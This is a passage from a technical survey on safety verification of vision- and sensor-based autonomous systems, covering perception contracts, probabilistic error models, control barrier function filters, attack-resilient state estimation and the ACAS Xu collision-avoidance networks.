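| Safe flights inside the proved environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights outside them | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The last two rows show that the algorithm separates good conditions from bad ones well, but not that the theorem applies, because it requires every reading to conform. The 30 simulated landings produced about 30,000 readings, of which roughly 410 fell outside the contract, or nearly 14 per landing. In one landing the aircraft left the region it was proved never to leave, although it stayed inside the required boxes. The record is probably good despite these violations because the proof allows for the worst permitted reading at every step, which leaves a margin that a few bad readings don't use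 up.

Li, Yang and colleagues use a standard inequality to limit how far the true conformance rate can lie below the measured one. For n independent samples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n)

where p is the true rate and p̂ the measured one. With 40,000 samples and δ = 0.001, the gap is about 0.9 percentage points. More samples reduce this gap, but they can't turn a rate of 92% into the 100% that the theorem needs. The inequality also strictly requires samples that played no part in fitting the contract, whereas the algorithm fits and counts on the same ones. And the true rate here is the rate under the sampling distribution used to build the contract. Li, Yang and colleagues name a change in that distribution after deployment as a limitation.

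Miao and colleagues list lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight among the earlier uses of perception contracts. For formation flight, Hsieh, Koh and colleagues found in *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022) that the error in a vision-based position estimate grows with the distance between the aircraft. Their contract therefore uses coarser steps at longer range, and they prove that the control algorithm still converges.

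Recent work often builds the bound by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses calibration data to set a limit that a new error will stay within with a chosen probability. It doesn't assume a particular error distribution, but the new data must be exchangeable with the calibration data, which roughly means drawn in the same way. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that a single limit for all states is wasteful, because a camera's estimates are much worse near the edge of its view than in the middle. It calculates a separate limit for each category of state and uses these limits in a safety filter. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) also varies the limit with the state, and combines it with a closed-loop calculation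 of every state the system can reach. It criticises earlier work for picking a noise bound by hand, which gives no formal guarantee about the real system.

A guarantee without probabilities can still rest on a bound learned from data. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a path and a controller together for systems that steer by camera or lidar (a laser range sensor). In a driving test, all its runs were safe, compared with 93% for an earlier method. The paper describes the guarantee as hard "given a valid overbound" on the perception error, and a calibration procedure supplies that bound.

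### Deriving the weakest assumption automatically

The main difficulty with the basic assume-guarantee rule was choosing the assumption by hand. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute it without images or any knowledge of the network. The method produces the weakest assumption, which admits exactly the sequences of network outputs that keep the system safe.

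Their case is the aircraft that taxis with TaxiNet. The network estimates the distance from the centre line and the angle of the aircraft to it, and a controller then chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and within 35° of straight ahead. In the simplest version, the distance falls into one of three bands (left, centre or right), and so does the angle. The calculation goes like this:

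1. Combine the controller with the model of the aircraft's motion, and leave out the camera and the network. Let the estimates take any value at any time.
2. Add an error state, which the model enters when the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.
3. Hide everything except the signals that the assumption may mention. For use during operation, these are the estimates alone, since the aircraft doesn't know its true position.
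4. Merge the situations that the visible signals can't tell apart. If any situation in a merged group is an error, count the whole group as one.
5. Place no restriction on sequences that the controller and aircraft can never produce.
6. Delete the error state and every step that leads to it. The sequences that remain form the assumption.

In the three-band version, the assumption has 7 states and the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. With 101 bands for the distance, the assumption has 301 states, the model has 92,709, and the calculation takes about 80 seconds.

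If step 3 also keeps the true positions visible, the result gives separate requirements for each position. For example, if the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing right, three estimates are safe: right-hand band pointing right, right-hand band pointing straight, and centre band pointing right. All three make the controller turn left, although ordinary accuracy tests would count the last two as mistakes.

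The version that uses estimates alone depends, less obviously, on the model having no wind or wheel slip. A network that always reports "centre and straight" satisfies the assumption whatever the camera images show. This is safe in the model because the aircraft begins centred and straight and only the controller's commands move it. If a gust pushed a real aircraft sideways while the network kept reporting "centre and straight", the assumption would still hold and the aircraft could leave the taxiway.

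The basic rule's second premise is that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that formally checking this premise is infeasible, for the reasons given at the start of this section. They propose using the assumption to test and train networks and to monitor their output at run time.

### Modelling the network by its error rates

A contract gives no result for a network that sometimes breaks it. The probabilistic alternative accepts that the network makes mistakes and asks how often they lead to an accident. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied it to the same taxiing aircraft. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it gave each answer for each true state. A table of such counts is a confusion matrix. For the aircraft's angle it was:

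| True angle | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each row by its total gives probabilities. The network classifies an aircraft pointing straight as straight with probability 4,748 / 7,035, or 67.5%, and as pointing left with probability 30.4%. These probabilities replace the camera and the network. Together with the controller and the model of motion, they form a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on the present one and on chance. The program PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns too far within a given number of steps.

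This calculation shows which mistakes are dangerous. The network reported "left" in 10.7% of the images in which the aircraft pointed right. After that mistake, the controller may turn the aircraft further right, and in the model that one command takes it past the permitted angle. The network reported "straight" for a right-pointing aircraft more than three times as often, but that mistake leaves the aircraft on its current heading and usually allows time to recover.

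The sample size also matters. The zero in the top row becomes a probability of exactly zero in the model, although finding no cases in 2,101 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14% (at 95% confidence). To account for this uncertainty, the paper also computes confidence intervals for the final result, but that calculation couldn't get beyond four steps in two hours, and it left out the transitions that never occurred in the data.

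*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* states two assumptions openly: that the images are representative, and that their distribution doesn't change over time. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much depends on the second one. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets. The network estimated the angle correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and joined them in sequences of two periods, each 20 steps long. These are the worst-case probabilities of an error:

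| Light in the two periods | Start centred and straight | Start at far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% | 39.9% |

(Each starting condition has to hold with a probability of at least 90%.)

The pooled row uses a single set of error rates for all images, as the earlier study did. Its figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis in good light and little more than half the true figure for one that taxis in the dark. Pooling treats the light as if it could change at random from one step to the next, but real darkness lasts, so the network's mistakes come in runs. The same problem can arise within the bright set. A skid mark that confuses the network in one image will probably confuse it in the next, but the model draws each error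 independently.

Their second study uses a simulated F1Tenth car, a small model racing car that steers by lidar. From a good starting position, the worst-case probability of an error was 6.9% over four right turns, 33.8% over four left turns, and zero on straight segments. These figures assume that the controller always has the correct segment type.

For a route that nobody knows in advance, Watson and colleagues prove a general rule. Suppose that every segment has an error probability of at most ε from a certain set of starting conditions, and that a car which gets through a segment safely meets those conditions again. Then the probability of an error within k segments is at most

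1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

If the track consists only of right turns and straights, the method works with ε = 0.13, which gives a bound of 43% after four segments. If left turns are also allowed, the smallest workable ε is 0.74, and the bound exceeds 93% after two segments. The bounds are valid but loose. The paper advises taking the absolute numbers "with a grain of salt" because the models of the car and aircraft are crude, and it recommends the method mainly for finding trends such as the weakness in left turns.

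Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure whether the error rates still apply in a new environment. They replace each probability with an interval and compute the lowest probability of safety, 1 − β, for any values in those intervals. They then collect runs from the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its true error rates lie inside the intervals. With confidence 1 − γ, then, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. If γ were 0.1 and β were 0.05, the overall probability of safety would be at least 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. In tests on a simulated car that climbs a hill using a camera, and on a synthetic navigation task, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from altered ones. It requires data with known true positions from the new environment, collected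 before the system operates there.

### Correcting the estimate while the car drives

All these methods use the true state, which a designer has in a simulator and a car on the road does not. Miao and colleagues turn the contract around. Given a reading y, they look for the set of states that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

The car then acts as if it were in the most dangerous state in this set. If the camera reports a gap of 40 m and the true gap could be anything from 30 to 45 m, the controller receives 30 m. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the system in R under two main conditions. The perception must conform to the contract, and any action that is safe in one state must also be safe in less dangerous states. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had already proposed learning a related set from data. It allowed the set to be only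 approximately correct, because full correctness was unrealistic with a noisy sensor.

The experiment used adaptive cruise control with lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real networks, which detected the car in front and the lane markings, the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended with the car colliding or leaving the lane. Correction made 33 of those 45 safe, or 73%, and the nine clear-weather scenarios remained safe.

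The corrected cars took 2.8% longer on average to finish than cars with perfect perception, so the correction didn't achieve safety just by making the cars crawl or stop. Comparing them with the uncorrected cars would mean little, because those crashed or left the lane in these scenarios.

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to imperfect conformance. They had trained a neural network to approximate M⁻¹, using about 5,000 pairs of states and readings, rather than computing it from a proved contract. On test data, the true state lay inside the predicted set 91.2% of the time. They found moments when it lay outside the set in the logs of all 12 failed runs, so the theorem didn't apply to those runs.

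This explanation is plausible but incomplete. At a rate of 91.2%, the true state probably also fell outside the set at times in many of the 33 successful runs, but the paper reports no separate rate for those runs. The controller clearly mattered too. On the same tracks and in the same weather, one controller had nine of the 12 failures, another had three, and the third had none. Some controllers may tolerate brief lapses in conformance better than others, or may steer the car into states where lapses are rarer.

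## Safety filters that tolerate limited sensor and actuator error

Miao and colleagues corrected the estimate that the controller receives. A safety filter instead changes the command that the controller sends. Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a formula h that gives every state x a number. The system may occupy only the states with h(x) ≥ 0, which make up the safe set. (The Hamilton-Jacobi filter described earlier uses the opposite sign.)

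### The barrier condition and the nearest safe command

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, start from equations of motion of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, f(x) is the part of the change that happens whatever the controller does, and g(x)u is the effect of the command u. Together they determine ḣ(x, u), the rate at which h changes under that command. The barrier condition is

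ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. Closer to the edge it must fall more slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If every safe state has a command that meets the condition, and the controller always sends such a command without abrupt jumps, then a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

The filter receives a proposed command u_d and solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

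minimise ‖u − u_d‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

A proposed command that meets the condition passes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter sends the nearest command that does meet it.

Suppose a warehouse cart must not cross a line on the floor. Let h be its distance from the line in metres, u its speed towards the line, and α(h) = 0.5h. Since ḣ = −u, the condition is u ≤ 0.5h. The cart may travel at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 m away, but only 1 m/s when it is 2 m away. If the controller commands 5 m/s at 2 m, the filter sends 1 m/s instead. The cart slows as it approaches the line and never reaches it.

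### Neural barrier functions

Finding a good h by hand is hard for a complicated machine, so researchers often train a neural network to serve as h. They then have to prove that the network is a valid barrier function. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks two properties. The network's output must be negative for every state outside the permitted region, and every state with h ≥ 0 must have a command, within the actuators' limits, that meets the barrier condition. The second property is harder to check because it involves the network's slope as well as its output.

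Their program applies branch and bound to both, region by region across the state space. It verified a network with two layers of 64 neurons in 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for an older solver. It took 145 seconds to verify a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, on which the older solver timed out. Another network with two layers of 64 neurons, for a different system, took 36 minutes and three million regions, so the difficulty depends on the machine as well as the network. A verified network, like a hand-written h, protects the machine only if the theorem's other conditions hold.

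### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the filter knows the exact state and the true equations of motion, and that the actuators can deliver any command it chooses, without delay. The table shows what happens to the cart when only one of these assumptions fails. In each case the cart is 10 m from the line and the controller keeps commanding 5 m/s.

| Assumption | Violation | Furthest point past the line |
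|---|---|---|
| Exact state | The sensor reads 3 m too long | 3 m |
| Known dynamics | A slope adds 0.5 m/s towards the line | 1 m |
| Enough control authority | The cart can slow by only 1 m/s² | 2.5 m |
| Immediate execution | Commands take effect 2 s late | 5 m |

On the slope, the cart settles 1 m past the line, where the filter's commanded reverse speed equals the speed at which the slope pushes it forward. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives general conditions under which a system under disturbance still stays within a set, though a larger one than the original. A designer who can bound the disturbance can therefore move the line back by the distance the cart could overshoot, but the safety guarantee then assumes that the disturbance stays within that bound.

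### Too little control authority

Dean and colleagues' definition sets no limit on the size of the command, but real motors and brakes have limits. Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, use the term saturation for a state in which no command within the limits meets the barrier condition. When the cart is 10 m from the line and moving at 5 m/s, the rule u ≤ 0.5h requires it to decelerate at 2.5 m/s². If it can decelerate at only 1 m/s², it crosses the line at 2.2 m/s, however well the filter works.

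The filter's optimisation problem then has no solution. Engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the program violate the condition at a heavy penalty, so the filter always returns a command. Liu and colleagues point out that the safety guarantee still fails. The slack variable also makes the failure easier to miss, because the filter returns a command instead of an error. The software can still detect that the slack is above zero and switch to a backup, but a wrong distance reading gives it no similar signal to check.

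The filtering problem may have no solution when a state limit and an actuator limit apply together, even if it has one under each limit alone. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) note this in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* and derive a formula for checking whether the two limits are compatible. For linear systems, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, compute the region in which a solution exists.

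The usual fix is to shrink the safe set until it contains only states from which the machine can still recover. For the cart, h could be the distance minus v²/2b, where v is the speed and b is the strongest deceleration available. With b = 1 m/s², a cart at 5 m/s needs 12.5 m to stop, so the new set excludes the starting state in the table. The guarantee now depends on b. If a wet floor reduces b to 0.8 m/s², the cart needs 15.6 m to stop, so braking at 12.5 m leaves it about 3 m past the line.

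Most machines have no such simple formula. Liu and colleagues trained a network to shrink the set. Their algorithm searches the edge of the set for the states with the worst saturation and adjusts the network to remove them. They tested it on a simulated drone balancing a pendulum, a system with ten state variables. An adequate command existed at 99.0% of the sampled edge states, compared with 78.7% for a hand-designed barrier function. Between 99.0% and 99.6% of simulated flights stayed safe, depending on the controller, compared with 79% to 80% for the hand-designed function. Liu and colleagues gave up formal guarantees to handle a system of this size, and they assume that its equations are fully known.

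In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) avoid computing the whole set of safe states in advance. Their filter repeatedly simulates what a simple backup controller would do over the next second. A state counts as safe only if the backup controller would stay within the limits and bring the machine into a small region already known to be safe. This assumes that the real machine responds to the backup controller as the simulated one does.

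### Commands that take effect late

A delayed command acts on a later state than the one the filter chose it for. In the last row of the table, the cart receives commands of 5 m/s until it is 10 m from the line. The filter then sends lower speeds, but the cart carries out the old commands for two more seconds and covers the whole 10 m. Over the next two seconds, it carries out the commands that the filter sent on the way to the line, which fall steadily from 5 m/s to zero. These take the cart 5 m past the line, although every command met the barrier condition when the filter sent it.

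Kiss and colleagues fix this with a predictor. The filter keeps a list of the commands it has already sent, computes where they will take the machine, and applies the barrier condition to that future state. At 10 m, the cart's predicted position under those commands would be exactly on the line, so the filter would command it to stop.

The prediction requires the exact delay and the true equations of motion, and Kiss and colleagues say that engineers seldom know either. To account for prediction error, Kiss and colleagues add a margin, which requires a bound on how much that error can change the controller's output. They tested this in a simulation of adaptive cruise control. The predictor also starts from the current state, so a sensor error causes an error in the prediction.

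*Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) states the further assumption that commands sent before the filter is switched on will keep the system safe until the filter's first command takes effect. If the cart's filter is switched on at 8 m instead of 10 m, the cart passes the line by 2 m whatever the filter does.

### A margin for estimation error

Measurement-robust barrier functions, which Dean and colleagues introduced, require a stricter condition at the estimated state x̂:

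ḣ(x̂, u) − (a + b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

Both a and b grow in proportion to ε, a bound on the estimation error. (This b is not the deceleration above.) The condition includes the size of the command because the command's effect may depend on the true state, of which the filter has only an estimate. For the cart, b is zero and the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5(ĥ − ε), where ĥ is the measured distance. With ε = 3 m, the cart stays behind the line even if the sensor reads 3 m too long. If the sensor reads 3 m too short, the cart stops 6 m early.

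Cosner and colleagues tested the idea on a Segway that drove at 1 m/s towards a limit 2 m away and used a camera to estimate its position. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit while the true position passed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter and an error bound of 0.4 m, both positions stayed within the limit.

Cosner and colleagues chose the 0.4 m error bound by comparing the camera's estimates with a motion-capture system, so the guarantee assumes that the error stays within this bound in other lighting and surroundings. The values of a and b also depend on how steeply certain functions change from state to state. The team estimated some of these slopes by sampling simulated states and taking the largest value, which doesn't rule out a steeper slope between the samples.

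### Bounds computed at run time

A single error bound is too cautious for easy images and may be too small for difficult ones. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, compute a new bound at every step, using a neural network verifier while the machine runs:

1. The filter considers every image that differs from the camera's image by at most ε in each pixel.
2. The verifier bounds the estimates that the perception network could give for those images.
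3. The filter widens these bounds by the network's ordinary error, which gives a box that contains the true state.
4. If the proposed command is safe from every state in the box, the filter lets it through. Otherwise it picks the command whose worst case is best.

The test used a simulated taxiing aircraft that had to stay within 10 m of the centre line. Changes of at most 0.021 per pixel, chosen to mislead the network, drove the unfiltered aircraft off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway, and each step took about 0.03 seconds. Over one 3 m stretch, the box of possible positions extended beyond the runway's edge. The filter ordered the hardest possible right turn, which moved the aircraft away from the edge wherever in the box it was.

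The theorem requires bounds on the image changes and on the network's ordinary error. A shadow or a mark on the lens can change some pixels by far more than 0.021, and the box may then not contain the true state. The theorem also requires one direction of control to be safe for all possible states near the edge of the safe set. An obstacle straight ahead breaks this condition, because some possible positions require a left turn and others a right turn.

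A later comparison shows the effect. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, found that GUARDIAN often failed to get round an obstacle in time and sometimes hit it. They could not run it on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, because its calculations grow exponentially with that number. For the other filters they simulated 1,000 quadrotor flights at each error level:

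| Filter | Collisions, error level 0.1 | Collisions, error level 0.3 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 0.01 ms |
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Small fixed margin | 0% | 15.5% | 0.51 ms |
| Large fixed margin | 0% | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
| Margin adjusted in flight | 0% | 15.7% | 0.54 ms |
| Command safe for every possible state | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
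| Worst case for drift only | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The last two filters are their own. "Drift" is the part of ḣ that doesn't depend on the command. The filter in the second-to-last row uses the worst-case drift but evaluates the command's effect only at the estimated state, so it avoids the conflict between left and right. This leaves a gap in the proof, which a quick calculation after each step can sometimes close. The learned margin comes from a network that first imitates this filter and then trains on simulated runs. The resulting filter is nearly as fast as the ordinary one but has no formal guarantee.

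Rober and his co-authors also ran the learned filter on a robot dog that navigated by its own odometry, which underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18%. They added a sideways error of 15 cm. The ordinary filter kept the robot clear of two obstacles in 7 of 10 trials, and the learned filter in all 10. Ten trials per filter are too few to measure the difference well. The researchers had also seen the drift in earlier runs and set the error bound to cover it.

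### Shields that depend on calibration data

Conformal prediction, used earlier to bound perception errors, can also supply the filter's set of possible states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) combines it with a shield, a table that lists the permitted actions for each state. An action is listed if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next few steps is at most λ, assuming the safest choices after that action. For each image, the perception network returns a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits only actions listed for every state in the set.

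Like other conformal bounds, this one requires the images in operation to resemble the calibration images. The shield itself disturbs this condition, because it changes the machine's actions and therefore where the camera takes its pictures. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield on and repeating the process, but they leave to later work whether this would establish the guarantee they want.

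They do prove that, with perfect perception and a shield that always leaves at least one permitted action, the probability of an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, the same form as Watson and colleagues' bound for unknown routes. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value they tested, the bound reaches 96% after 30 steps.

In the taxiing example, which used images from a simulated robot on a taxiway, a higher confidence level made failures rarer but produced larger sets of possible states. The shield then more often found no action that was safe in all of them, and the robot got stuck. The robot was more likely to complete its run at 95% confidence than with an ordinary shield that treated perception as perfect, but less likely at 99% and above because it got stuck so often. Whether a stuck robot is safe depends on whether it can stop where it is or hand over to a person.

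### Estimating the state when some sensors are under attack

All these filters need the errors to be small or rare. Sensor spoofing can produce errors of any size, and a different body of theory instead assumes a limit on the number of corrupted sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, consider a linear system in which an attacker controls up to s sensors and can make them report anything. A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state. They prove that the true state can be recovered uniquely if and only if the system remains observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

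The number is 2s rather than s because nobody knows which sensors are corrupt. Suppose two different states could both explain the readings, each with its own group of s corrupt sensors. The readings from all the sensors outside the two groups must then fit both states. That can't happen if those remaining sensors are enough to determine the state. If they aren't, an attacker can produce readings that fit both states. When three sensors each measure position and one is corrupt, the correct position is the one the other two agree on. With only two sensors, nobody can tell which one is corrupt. The state can never be recovered once half the sensors are corrupt.

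Having many sensors doesn't by itself let a system tolerate a corrupt one. A car with one position sensor and five speed sensors can't tolerate a single corrupt sensor, because if the position sensor is the corrupt one, the speed sensors alone don't reveal where the car is.

The theorem assumes exact linear equations, no noise in the honest sensors, and a fixed set of corrupt sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) confirms that the 2s condition gives exact recovery in the noiseless case and extends the approach to noisy systems. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) also allows the attacker to corrupt up to r actuators. A stronger form of observability, which allows for 2r unknown inputs and 2s missing sensors, is necessary and sufficient for recovering the state, possibly with a delay.

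The limit s is an assumption about the world. Three cameras of the same type count as three sensors, but fog or a flaw in their shared software can corrupt all of them at once.

### A stress test on a simulated humanoid

Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, tested several filters on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that had to reach goals with its arms without touching obstacles. They left the simulated world unchanged and corrupted only the distances that the filters received. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10 in one test and delayed the distances by up to ten simulation steps in another. Each run lasted 2,000 steps.

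- **Potential field**, which pushes the robot away from obstacles: collisions rose sharply even at low and medium noise, but this filter had the fewest collisions under delay.
- **Safe set algorithm**, which keeps a safety score within limits: it did comparatively well under noise but had the most collisions at the longest delay.
- **Control barrier function** and **sublevel safe set**, a related method: both stayed fairly stable under noise.
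- **Sliding mode**, which reacts when the robot reaches the edge of the safe region: collisions rose moderately with noise.

Under delay the differences between filters were smaller. Ghosh and colleagues plot the noise and delay results as graphs, and give exact counts for a third test, in which they varied the number of obstacles. These are the numbers of time steps spent in collision:

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
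|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Sublevel safe set | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |

No filter was best in every test, so a ranking from clean simulations is a poor guide to behaviour with bad sensor data. The exact order deserves little weight, because the study covers one task and long computing times limited the number of runs. Three of the five filters also had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, which may be chance. Some runs repeatedly printed "No Solution", which means that no command could satisfy the optimisation problem. Ghosh and colleagues didn't count these messages, so nobody can tell how many collisions came from wrong distances and how many from constraints the robot could not meet.

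## Computer analyses that found failures behind verified networks

A machine that relies on a verified network can still fail even when every sensor and actuator works as assumed. Researchers had proved many properties of the ACAS Xu networks before a computer search found that the same networks could steer an aircraft into a near collision. Other analyses found that some networks certified by verifiers failed in the rounded arithmetic of real computers.

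### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

The designers of ACAS Xu computed the best advice for a very large number of situations and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is too large for many aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 MB.

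Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and takes the five measurements described earlier as input. The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine possibilities) determine which network runs. The network scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn of 1.5° per second, and a strong left or right turn of 3° per second.

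Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented one of the first verifiers able to handle networks of this size, and used it to check ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
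| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved |
| Intruder straight ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved |
| Six properties about consistent advice, each in one region of inputs | 1 each | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 timed out |

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The single violation in the last row exposed a disagreement with the lookup table, and they planned to remove that disagreement by retraining. These networks have served as a benchmark for many later verifiers.

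All ten properties are open-loop, and an open-loop property can mean very little for safety. The third row covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 ft away, with the aircraft flying at no less than 980 ft/s and the intruder at no less than 960 ft/s. The two meet in under a second, and in that time even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 ft sideways. So although the proof is correct, two aircraft at the same altitude will pass within 500 ft of each other whatever the network advises.

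Katz and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They left to future work the question of whether following the advisories actually avoids collisions.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took up that question. They made five assumptions, all of them favourable to the system:

- the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed;
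- the aircraft also keeps a constant speed, and adjusts its heading once a second;
- each advisory produces exactly its nominal rate of turn;
- the sensors make no errors;
- the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately.

A real collision-avoidance system has to handle encounters like these as well as much worse ones, so a system that fails here can't be safe in general.

Each encounter begins with the two aircraft more than 60,760 ft (18.5 km) apart, just outside the networks' range. It ends in a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 ft horizontally with no vertical separation. The aircraft using the networks may fly at any speed from 100 to 1,200 ft/s (about 110 to 1,320 km/h), and the intruder at any speed up to 1,200 ft/s.

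The networks accept far too many inputs to try one by one. Bak and Tran therefore analysed a version that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network runs. This leaves a finite number of inputs, and a computer can simply run the network on each one that matters. They also searched backwards, which saves work because the near-collision zone has an area about 15,000 times smaller than the networks' range. The search works like this:

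1. Divide all near collisions into cells by position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the vertical separation is changing. The coarsest grid gives 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, compute the states the two aircraft could have been in one second earlier. The equations of motion are linear for a fixed turn rate, so this calculation is exact.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those states, and keep only the states in which the advice would have led to the cell.
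4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, no encounter ends in that cell. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, the search has found a complete path from a permitted start to a near collision.
5. Replay that encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If it turns out to be safe, halve one of the grid steps and search again.

Bak and Tran prove that this process must end with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a near collision in the original system. It usually found a near collision in less than a minute.

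In one example, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is slow and the two still nearly collide. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. Low speed alone doesn't make a near collision unavoidable, because an intruder at 1,200 ft/s takes about 50 seconds to cover 60,760 ft, and even an aircraft at 100 ft/s travels roughly 5,000 ft in that time, ten times the separation it needs.

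In another, more worrying example, the intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. The networks then command a turn back into that path, causing a near collision that would not have happened without the system.

A longer encounter lasts 159 seconds and involves an intruder flying at only 390.1 ft/s. A few seconds before the near collision, the advice switches from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180° to +180°. These angles represent the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

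### A narrow proof, and what random simulation missed

Many of the unsafe encounters had a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed. For speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, they proved the rounded version safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. For speeds from 950 to 1,000 ft/s, the proof failed, and using a finer grid, they found a near collision in the original system at 964.1 ft/s.

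The proof covers little of practical interest. A speed of 1,000 ft/s is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises. The proof also applies only to the rounded version, so the original networks could still fail at these speeds. The analysis checks the separation only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at a combined 2,200 ft/s cross the 1,000 ft width of the near-collision zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time. The gap between checks doesn't affect the near collisions they found, since an aircraft inside the zone during a check is too close.

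Other researchers had earlier used 227 processor-hours to prove a simpler related system safe, but only for an aircraft flying at 200 ft/s and an intruder at 185 ft/s. At the same two speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe in about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. A proof limited to those speeds would not have covered any of the near collisions described above.

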